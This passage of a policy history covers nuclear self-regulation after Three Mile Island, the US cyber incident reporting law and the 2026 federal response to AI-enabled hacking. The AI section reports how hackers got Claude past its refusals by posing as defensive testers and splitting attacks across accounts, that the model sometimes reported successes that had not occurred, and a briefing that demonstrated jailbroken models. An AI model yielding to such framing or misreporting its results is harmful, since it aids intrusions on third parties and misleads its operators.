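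Congress settled on a compromise in the NRC's authorisation act of June 1980. A new plant needed an adequate emergency plan, but the NRC could accept one from the plant's owner if the state and local governments had none. The agency's rule followed in August and also required existing plants to improve their plans. In practice, local governments could still block a plant. Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and the reactor's owner finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

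The same act strengthened the NRC's penalties, which the accident had shown to be weak. The agency had found 148 violations at Met Ed and fined the company a record $155,000, but the fine would have been $725,000 without statutory limits. Congress raised the maximum fine per violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and removed the monthly cap.

### An inspectorate run by the industry

Utility executives realised that a badly run plant anywhere could ruin all of them. They also wanted to keep the NRC out of the management of their companies. Within two weeks of the accident they formed a committee, which soon created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. INPO opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for 200 professional staff. The executives' committee predates the report of Carter's panel by six months, although Claims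 Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's creation to a recommendation from that panel.

INPO sends teams to plants, including experienced staff borrowed from other utilities, and gives each plant a grade. It has no legal power to close a reactor, so it relies on the people who can change how a plant is run. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session where chief executives see plants ranked from best to worst. In a presentation on why the system works, James Ellis, a former president of INPO, also listed confidentiality, follow-up inspections and insurance rates. A poor grade can therefore cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive.

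Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, published soon after INPO's creation, proposed going much further by abolishing the NRC and the government's nuclear insurance programme, so that private insurers would enforce safety standards. The government kept both. A case from 1987 suggests why peer pressure might not have been enough. The NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, and it closed the plant for two years, which stopped it from earning money. INPO pressed the owner's board to replace its top executives, and the board did so.

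The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the plants' shared dependence on the worst performer. Rees concluded from more than a hundred interviews that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO had done much to transform them. He considered this a surprising success for self-regulation, though one that depended on the NRC's power in the background. It also depended on unusual conditions. There were few companies, they competed little, and the public blamed all of them for one company's failure. Confidentiality encourages plants to admit problems to INPO, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the grades reflect safety.

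After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, but Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Wolak and Taylor also examined INPO for lessons about controlling risk in finance.

### Whether plants became safer

The available figures improved a great deal, though not immediately. From the mid-1980s American plants had fewer emergency shutdowns and safety system failures, and their workers received less radiation. Reactors also produced power for about 70 per cent of the year in the late 1980s, up from 50 to 60 per cent in the 1970s. That increase matters for safety as well as profit, since a plant that often breaks down cannot run for long.

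These measures cover events that might lead to a serious accident, because serious accidents themselves are too rare to give useful counts. They also cannot separate the effects of the NRC's rules, INPO's inspections, and the experience that operators gained over a decade. In *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), Nichols and Wildavsky doubted that the rules had helped as much as regulators assumed. They argued that each added device interacts with the rest of a plant and can create a new way for the plant to fail.

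Other critics thought the NRC had done too little. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, quotes an NRC commissioner who complained in 1985 that most of his colleagues were hostile to regulation. He said the agency itself put the chance of another severe accident in the next twenty years at about 50-50. None occurred in the United States in that time, but this is weak evidence of success because the estimate already gave even odds of no accident. The improvement in many separate indicators is better evidence and makes a real gain in safety likely, though its size and causes remain uncertain.

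### The decline in reactor orders

The dates do not support the common belief that Three Mile Island alone ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Utilities placed their last order of that period in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...*, 2011). About 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey, 2013).

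The industry's main problem was that it had overestimated demand for electricity. Electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, but growth fell to around 3 per cent after the oil crises of the 1970s. Utilities normally aimed to have 15 to 20 per cent more generating capacity than peak demand required. The national margin was 35 per cent by 1975 and stayed at 30 per cent or more through 1984. Interest rates rose to about 20 per cent around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took many years to finish. Builders had also started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, without a comparable accident.

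The remaining 60 per cent of cancellations came during or after 1979, when new safety rules, high interest rates and surplus capacity affected the same projects at once, so this evidence does not show how many would have happened without the accident. Koomey and Hultman judge that the other causes together mattered more than the accident for new orders, but they did not estimate each one's effect. They accept that the NRC's rules delayed some plants and raised their costs. The accident also reduced public support. In a *New York Times* and CBS poll, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in July 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979.

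Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue, on the contrary, that the accident turned the public against nuclear power, halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back research. They start from an official ambition of 1,000 plants by 2000. Utilities had largely given up on that kind of expansion before March 1979, so comparing the outcome with 1,000 plants overstates what the accident prevented. The accident may still have kept orders from recovering once interest rates fell, but surplus generating capacity makes an early recovery unlikely. Construction continued on reactors already under way, and the NRC issued full-power licences to more than forty of them during the 1980s.

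## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, 2020 to 2022

No federal agency regulated the computer networks of American companies in general the way the NRC regulated nuclear plants. Some industries, such as banking and health care, had their own rules, but many companies did not have to tell the federal government about a serious break-in. The SolarWinds espionage campaign, which became public in December 2020, and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021 led Congress to change this in March 2022. In November 2026, companies still did not have to file reports under the new law because the government had not finished the regulation that puts the requirement into effect.

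### Equifax in 2017

A larger breach a few years earlier had led to no such law. Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, keeps financial records on most American adults. In May 2017 intruders got into its systems through a flaw in Apache Struts, a common piece of web software. The software's developers had published a fix two months earlier. Equifax noticed the intrusion on 29 July and told the public on 7 September. The intruders had taken personal data on about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers.

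Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as chief executive, testified at four congressional hearings in three days that October. The Republican staff of the House oversight committee later concluded that the breach had been entirely preventable. Members introduced several bills to set a national standard for protecting personal data and notifying the people affected, but none became law. Congress did make credit freezes free in a May 2018 banking law. The Federal Trade Commission, using powers it already had, reached a settlement in 2019 that could cost Equifax up to $700 million.

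By 2018 every state had its own breach notification law. Businesses wanted a single federal standard to replace these laws, but consumer groups and state attorneys general feared it would be weaker than the strongest state laws. Both sides could tolerate the existing arrangement, so neither had much reason to compromise. The Equifax breach also did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because the harm was spread thinly across the country and much of it was a higher risk of later fraud.

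### SolarWinds

On 8 December 2020 the cybersecurity company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen some of its tools. Five days later it reported that they had got in through Orion, a program that large organisations used to manage their networks. The hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from Orion's maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then went further into the systems of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

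The hackers had been inside some of these networks for months. The government learned of the break-in to its own departments from FireEye, a private company that had no general legal duty to report it. If FireEye had kept quiet, the campaign might have gone on much longer.

The Senate Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on 23 February 2021 with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of FireEye, SolarWinds and the security company CrowdStrike. Smith and FireEye's Kevin Mandia supported some kind of duty to notify the government. Amazon, whose cloud servers the hackers had rented, declined to appear.

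The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of lawmakers, officials and outside experts that Congress had set up, had already recommended a national incident reporting law in March 2020. Congress had previously preferred voluntary measures. A 2012 bill on the security of critical infrastructure died in the Senate after business groups opposed it, and a 2015 law gave legal protection to companies that chose to share information about threats. SolarWinds gave supporters of a mandatory rule an example of what the government could miss, but espionage inside office networks caused little disruption that the public could see.

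### Colonial Pipeline and the first responses

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021 its staff found that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted some of the company's business computers and was demanding a ransom. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline in case the attack spread to the systems that controlled it, and paid the ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and thousands of filling stations in the Southeast ran out before the pipeline restarted on 12 May.

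Colonial told the FBI on the first day but did not contact the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps companies defend their networks. CISA's acting head, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee on 11 May that his agency had heard from the FBI. A company could cooperate with law enforcement and still leave CISA, which was responsible for warning other potential victims, to learn of an attack from someone else.

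President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May, five days after the Colonial shutdown. White House officials had been preparing it since the winter in response to SolarWinds, and most of it addressed problems exposed by that attack. The order directed federal agencies to encrypt data, require more than a password at login, and keep better records of network activity. It also started work on security standards for software the government buys, and on contract clauses requiring technology suppliers to report incidents. Because the order relied on the president's authority over agencies and their purchasing, it imposed no duties on pipeline companies. The Colonial shutdown affected the order's reception and perhaps its signing date, but had little influence on its contents.

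The pipeline directives were a direct response to Colonial. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was responsible for pipeline security but had issued only voluntary guidelines. A 2001 law let it issue binding security directives without seeking public comment first. On 27 May it ordered the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a security coordinator who could be reached at any time, and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protective measures.

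The TSA's speed led to problems with the July directive. Operators complained that it prescribed technical steps that did not suit their equipment, and a year later the TSA replaced many of those steps with broader security goals. It also lengthened the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Still, within three weeks of the incident, the agency had created an enforceable reporting duty for the affected industry.

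Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified before the Senate and House homeland security committees on 8 and 9 June. He said the attackers had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password. House members asked why the company had put off a voluntary security review that the TSA had offered. The executive order and the first directive were already in place, so the hearings cannot have caused either, but they did help lawmakers who wanted a law covering other industries.

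### The defence bill

By the end of September 2021, Congress had three proposals for making companies report cyber incidents. Senators Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins wanted companies to report within 24 hours or face fines. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman, the leaders of the Senate homeland security committee, proposed deadlines of 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. Representative Yvette Clarke's proposal also gave companies at least 72 hours to report incidents. Business groups preferred the longer deadline, arguing that a company in the first day of an attack knows too little to report anything useful.

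The measure's sponsors, who came from both parties and both chambers, tried to attach it to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts proposals that might not get a vote of their own. The House included Clarke's text in September. The senators agreed on a compromise in November, but Senator Rick Scott of Florida objected that the ransom clause would reach businesses outside critical infrastructure. Negotiators ran out of time to resolve his objection, and the final defence bill, seven months after the Colonial attack, left out incident reporting altogether.

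Peters and Portman included a revised text in a new package of cybersecurity bills on 8 February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the Senate passed the package without opposition on 1 March. Congress then moved the reporting provisions into a $1.5 trillion government funding bill (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. Congress Passes Cyber Incident and Ransom Payment Reporting Requirement*). Biden signed the funding bill on 15 March.

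### What the 2022 Act requires

The *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* applies to organisations in critical infrastructure, which includes finance, energy, health care, telecommunications and information technology. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, traces this category to a 2013 presidential directive. Congress told CISA to decide by regulation which organisations in these sectors would have to report, considering how much damage a disruption could do, how likely attackers were to target the organisation, and whether a break-in there could help them disrupt other infrastructure.

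An incident has to be "substantial" to count. The U.S. Code, where the Act now appears, lists the kinds that CISA's definition must draw on:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system, or a serious effect on the safety of operational systems;
- a disruption of business or industrial operations, for example by ransomware;
- unauthorised access or disruption that comes through a cloud provider, another outside company that holds data, or a compromised supplier.

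Colonial is a clear example of the second kind and SolarWinds of the third. The definition excludes near misses, which are events that came close to harming information or computer systems but did not. It also excludes intrusions that a system's owner has requested in good faith, such as a security test. Leaving out near misses saves companies much paperwork, but near misses can be valuable warnings, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was in 1977.

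A covered organisation has 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that such an incident has occurred. It has 24 hours to report a ransom payment, even if the attack was too small to count as a covered incident. The report must describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attackers used, the defences in place and anything known about who was responsible. The organisation must also preserve relevant data and send updates until it has dealt with the incident. CISA then has 24 hours to share the report with other federal agencies that need it.

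Companies had long worried that a report would become evidence against them. The Act therefore bars lawsuits based solely on the filing of a report, and it keeps reports, and drafts prepared solely for filing, out of court proceedings. It also exempts them from freedom of information requests. The law firm Gibson Dunn points out that the protection does not cover the incident itself. Customers can still sue a company for losing their data and obtain its ordinary internal records.

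Regulators may not use information obtained only from these reports to take action against the reporting company, unless they let companies use the same report to meet the regulator's own reporting rules. They may use the information to write new cybersecurity regulations. The breach notification duty that Congress debated after Equifax would have required companies to tell the people whose data was stolen, whereas the 2022 Act requires them to report to the government in confidence, which gave businesses less to fear.

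If CISA has reason to believe that an organisation has failed to report, it first asks for the information. If it doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Information obtained by subpoena is less protected than reported information, since CISA can give it to regulators or prosecutors. State and local governments are exempt from these enforcement powers.

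The Act sets no fine for simply failing to report, although a company could lose the right to government contracts, according to the National Law Review. A company that keeps an incident secret mainly risks a later demand for the same information, which CISA can make only if it has learned of the incident from another source. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the Act makes it safer to send the alarm but only mildly penalizes silence.

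### The unfinished rule

These reporting duties take effect on dates that CISA sets in its final regulation, so none began when Biden signed the Act. Congress gave the agency 24 months to propose the regulation and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final regulation.

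CISA then aimed to finalize its cyber incident reporting rule in September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to scheduling problems caused by a DHS shutdown. In late September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had put "a lot of attention" into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). On 1 October, CISA sent the final text to the White House budget office for review.

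The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, told clients that the office often clears final rules within a few weeks and that companies wanting changes should quickly ask for meetings. The text was not public, so outsiders could not tell how far CISA had narrowed its proposal. Mascellino reported that the rule was still under review on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies then had to report incidents to CISA, which omits the TSA's orders to pipeline operators.

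| Measure | Legal authority | Time after the Colonial shutdown | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 | President's control of agencies and purchasing | 5 days | Federal agencies, and suppliers through later contract terms |
| First pipeline directive | Transport security law of 2001 | 20 days | About 100 pipeline operators |
| 2022 reporting Act | New statute | 10 months | No company until the final rule takes effect |
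| Final rule under the Act | 2022 Act | Unfinished after five and a half years | Organisations that the rule will define |

By November 2026, the wait had lasted almost six years from the disclosure of SolarWinds. The new-drug clause of 1938, by contrast, took effect on signing, and Congress wrote its main requirements into the law itself. In 2022, Congress reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest questions to CISA, including who must report and which incidents count. The same interests then argued about those questions again before the agency.

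Regulators with authority over particular industries could act sooner. In May 2022, banking agencies began requiring banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours, under a rule proposed before the Colonial Pipeline attack. The Securities and Exchange Commission used existing securities law to require listed companies to disclose major incidents to investors from December 2023. These separate duties gave the government more information but made CISA's task harder, because a company subject to several of them could reasonably object to reporting the same attack again.

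The Act requires monthly briefings on reported incidents for party leaders and the two homeland security committees, starting within 60 days after the rule takes effect. Until then, lawmakers depend on voluntary contacts and press reports, as they did in 2021.

### Colonial Pipeline or Ukraine?

SC Media traces the Act to SolarWinds and Colonial, and says fear of cyberattacks connected with the war in Ukraine made it more urgent. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote that political support had strengthened because American aid to Ukraine raised the risk of Russian retaliation. The Senate vote is the best evidence that the war increased support. One senator's objection had helped keep the measure out of the defence bill in December, but the Senate passed it without objection five days after the invasion, even though the Justice Department was complaining that reports would go to CISA and not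 straight to the FBI.

The contents of the Act came from events before the war in Ukraine. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the text derived from Peters and Portman's earlier proposal, which already had the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines in September 2021. Criminals seeking money had caused the most visible incident, which was reason enough for a rule about ransom payments. The main change between autumn and spring limited the ransom-reporting duty to critical infrastructure, which answered Scott's objection.

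The reporting provisions might have passed even without the invasion. Their sponsors had nearly succeeded in December and had started again before Russian troops crossed the border. Congress had to pass a funding bill by mid-March anyway, and the sponsors could attach the provisions to it. Because the provisions were a small part of that bill, the final votes are weak evidence of how much support they had on their own.

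Congress might still have passed a law in response to SolarWinds without the Colonial attack, but probably later and perhaps without the ransom clause. The two breaches explain why there was a bill to pass. The invasion probably brought the law forward by some months, since the sponsors could otherwise have tried the next defence bill at the end of 2022. Any urgency the invasion added did not last through the rulemaking.

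### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Executive Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents. Supporters compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates plane crashes, but the cyber board was part of DHS, and its 15 or so members were federal officials and private-company security experts who all had other jobs. It could not subpoena documents, compel testimony or fine anyone, and its recommendations were not binding. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to establish the board in law with limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

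Biden's order, which SolarWinds had prompted, told the board to begin with a public investigation of that incident. The board never carried it out, for reasons that experts told ProPublica were unclear. Its first report, in July 2022, covered Log4j, a flaw in widely used software that had come to light the previous December, and its second covered a group of young hackers called Lapsus$. ProPublica argues that a full account of SolarWinds would have been devastating to Microsoft, because the company had long known of a weakness in its software that the hackers used and had not fixed it. This does not establish that anyone kept the board away from the subject.

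The third report showed that a board could get results without the legal power to compel answers. It examined a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese state hackers read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded in April 2024 that a series of errors by the company had made the intrusion possible. The board's repeated questions also led Microsoft to correct its published explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial digital key. But Microsoft was a major government supplier under intense public pressure, and a company with less to lose could have refused to answer.

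In late 2024 the board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, he wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources" and focusing on national security, but did not name the board. The dismissals left no one to complete the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

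Two days later, a former adviser to two other DHS committees called the decision dangerous and purely political in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), and predicted that future committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. Most of the dismissed cyber board members said nothing in public, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Because the memo covered every advisory committee, it is weak evidence that the administration objected to this particular investigation. It is better evidence that the board had little protection, since a president had created it without a vote in Congress and an acting secretary could dismiss its members without one.

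In autumn 2026 lawmakers again proposed such a body, this time covering AI. Johnson (2026) reported in September that a bill from Senator Ed Markey would set up a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, DiMolfetta (2026) described another proposal, with sponsors from both parties (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

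## Briefings on AI hacking and the executive order of June 2026

The 2022 reporting law applies to organisations whose own computers attackers enter or disrupt. It would not clearly apply to a company whose AI model attackers had used against somebody else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in that position in September 2025, and two months later it chose to publish what had happened. In April 2026 it gave a second warning, about a new model it considered too good at hacking to release. Congress responded to both warnings with questions and meetings. The White House responded to the second with Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models early but let them refuse.

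### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the 2025 campaign in testimony printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). A human operator gave Claude a target. Claude surveyed the target's network, used widely available software to search it for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, and sorted any data it extracted by value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from surveying the network to breaking in.

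Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got round this by telling the model it was doing defensive security testing and by splitting each attack among many accounts so that every piece looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, roughly what ten people could have done under one manager.

The hackers had modest success, getting into a handful of the about 30 organisations they targeted. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported successes that had not occurred, so the operators had to check its claims. It used only techniques that security specialists already knew.

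Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, partly because the operators worked Chinese office hours, broke for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. It published its report on 13 November.

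### The December hearing

On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify three weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) broke the news the same day. The three Republican chairmen who signed the letter had the majority's powers behind them, but they requested his testimony rather than issuing a subpoena. Their footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. The committee was relying on Anthropic both for its account of the incident and for a witness to explain it.

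Graham testified in Amodei's place at the hearing on 17 December. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president; Eddy Zervigon, who runs the encryption company Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. No federal official testified, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said he hoped to hear soon from CISA.

The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and members asked about immigration and the electricity supply in Texas. Josh Brecheen, one of the two subcommittee chairmen presiding, admitted that many members "feel really unqualified to be in these discussions". Two Democrats, Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner, spent much of their time attacking President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Their criticism suited Anthropic, which had long wanted tighter export controls and asked for them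 again in Graham's statement.

Some of the most useful questions were about who in the government knew what. Representative Dale Strong asked how much CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, could see when someone misused an AI tool for hacking. Graham said he was not familiar with that. Brecheen asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, so that the committee could thank it, and Graham could not name one. Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks, and Graham pointed to the hackers' efforts to hide. The witnesses the committee had chosen were under oath but could not describe the government's side.

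Members also described the incident more dramatically than Anthropic did. Magaziner called it an AI-powered attack "against our country", and Andy Ogles, the other chairman, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Graham's written statement identified the targets as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may have been American.

### What the witnesses wanted

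Graham made three main proposals. He wanted Congress to write into law the testing done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that examined new models under voluntary agreements with their developers. He asked for better channels for AI companies and the government to warn each other about misuse. He also wanted companies to give capable models to the people who defend networks.

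Hansen also favoured equipping defenders, and described a Google tool that finds and repairs flaws in software. When Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI, Hansen cited Google's own voluntary security standards. Coates wanted software sellers to disclose which AI models their products contain and where those models come from. Zervigon, whose company sells encryption that a quantum computer could not break, asked for money and earlier deadlines for moving government networks to such encryption.

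Little of this was new. CAISI was already testing Claude, Anthropic had published its transparency proposals in July, and the information-sharing law dated from 2015, though it was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Thanedar wanted to renew the law for ten years, and Hansen and Coates supported a long renewal.

Congress chose a short extension. As of June, the law was due to expire on 30 September, according to Arnold &amp; Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The expiry date would have forced a decision even without a hearing, so even this extension is hard to credit to the espionage case. CAISI's testing stayed voluntary, and in a later written answer Graham again asked Congress to authorise the office permanently. Ogles closed the hearing by suggesting a working group of lawmakers and companies, which Axios reported as a possibility.

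### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws not yet known to a program's maker, in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also write working attacks and help non-experts find flaws. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found still had no fix.

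Anthropic instead gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software first. White's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. OpenAI soon released its own hacking model to a limited group.

Nobody had yet used Mythos to attack anyone, so the announcement was a warning of possible harm, and Anthropic had chosen when to make it. The reaction was still much faster than in November. Within days Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks to discuss how the model could affect their banks. Bessent and Powell were responsible for an industry that was obviously exposed, and they needed no new legal power to call a meeting.

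The White House had a more awkward relationship with Anthropic. The company had refused to supply its models to the Defense Department without guarantees against their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks collapsed in February, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April an appeals court declined to block the label. That month, Insurance Journal reported, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and other senior officials met Amodei and discussed Mythos. Agencies wanted to use the model to test their own systems, and President Trump said these talks had been "very good".

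By the end of April the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. The objection had no legal force of its own, but Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had good reason to take it seriously. Officials were therefore already influencing who could use a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) before any order gave them a procedure for doing so.

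### Two classified briefings and a demonstration

On Thursday 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models. Axios revealed the classified briefings five days later in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide said the companies had discussed both the risk to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular contact with congressional staff.

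The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped ensure that "Congress is asking the right questions", but he did not say what the staff had learned.

Members spoke much more freely about another briefing that week, on jailbroken models, meaning models whose safeguards have been bypassed. The presenters showed them how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, spent a short time typing questions and told reporters that what he saw was "very scary" and that "guardrails need to be attached". Ogles was struck that "most of it is readily off the shelf and easy to access", and added that Congress was "light years behind".

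These remarks were a reaction to the demonstration, not to Mythos. The demonstration dealt with violence against people and with tools that anyone could get, while Mythos was a hacking model that almost nobody could use. Holding back a new model does not restrict tools already in circulation. The demonstration, which members could watch and discuss, also prompted the public calls for safeguards.

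A more detailed request came from outside the committee on 13 May, when 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Only one of them, Vince Fong, had attended the December hearing. The members asked for a plan to handle the large number of software flaws that AI would find, since software makers might receive reports faster than they could check and fix them. They also wanted a voluntary framework for giving trusted defenders early access to new models, a way to detect sudden jumps in ability, and a list of legal obstacles that Congress could remove. They requested a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

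### From drug approval to a cancelled signing

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order on new models. Under the order, AI systems that might create vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He thought the testing would probably extend to every AI company, and said his colleagues were working on it "almost full time".

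The power to keep an unproven drug off the market came from the 1938 law, and a president could not create an equivalent for AI by order alone. At most, officials might have required some testing under an existing statute, as President Biden's order had. Hassett did not make clear whether companies would have to take part.

Meanwhile, voluntary testing was growing without an executive order. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

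The White House showed companies a draft order on 19 May. Under the draft, developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the period as at least 90 days, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes the draft's wording, which made 90 days the maximum. The draft was voluntary and ruled out licensing, so officials had abandoned any approval process like the one for drugs before the public argument over the order began.

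Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May and had invited technology executives to the ceremony, but he called it off a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to obstruct the American lead over China. The main outside opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks telephoned the president on the day of the planned signing. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, and that some officials in the vice-president's office and in Hassett's own council were sympathetic to them. OpenAI supported the order, and Anthropic had indicated that it favoured voluntary vetting.

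Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who called the order "just something doomers wanted" and said that Sacks "hated it". "Doomers" is a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Lennett attributes the line about doomers to Sacks, but the Axios report does not support this. The source gave Trump's own dislike of regulation as the main reason for the delay, so Trump may have needed little persuading from Sacks.

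### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The review period was the main change from the May draft.

| | Hassett's remarks, 6 May | Draft of 19 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access | Until a model is "proven safe" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
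| Before which release | Release "to the wild" | Release to trusted partners | Release to trusted partners |
| Compulsory for developers | Not stated | No | No |
| Licensing | Compared with drug approval | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for measuring how well a model can hack, and to set up a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA, which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, would use the benchmark results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Through the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the first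 outside users.

The 30-day period ends when a model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it, according to Latham &amp; Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). If the framework had existed in April and Anthropic had joined, the government could have had Mythos for up to 30 days before Apple or JPMorganChase got it.

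Secret benchmarks make it harder for attackers to learn what officials look for, but they also mean a developer may have to ask the government whether its own model is covered. State laws in California and New York instead use a public threshold based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can check for itself whether its model meets that threshold, though the number is only a rough guide to whether the model can hack.

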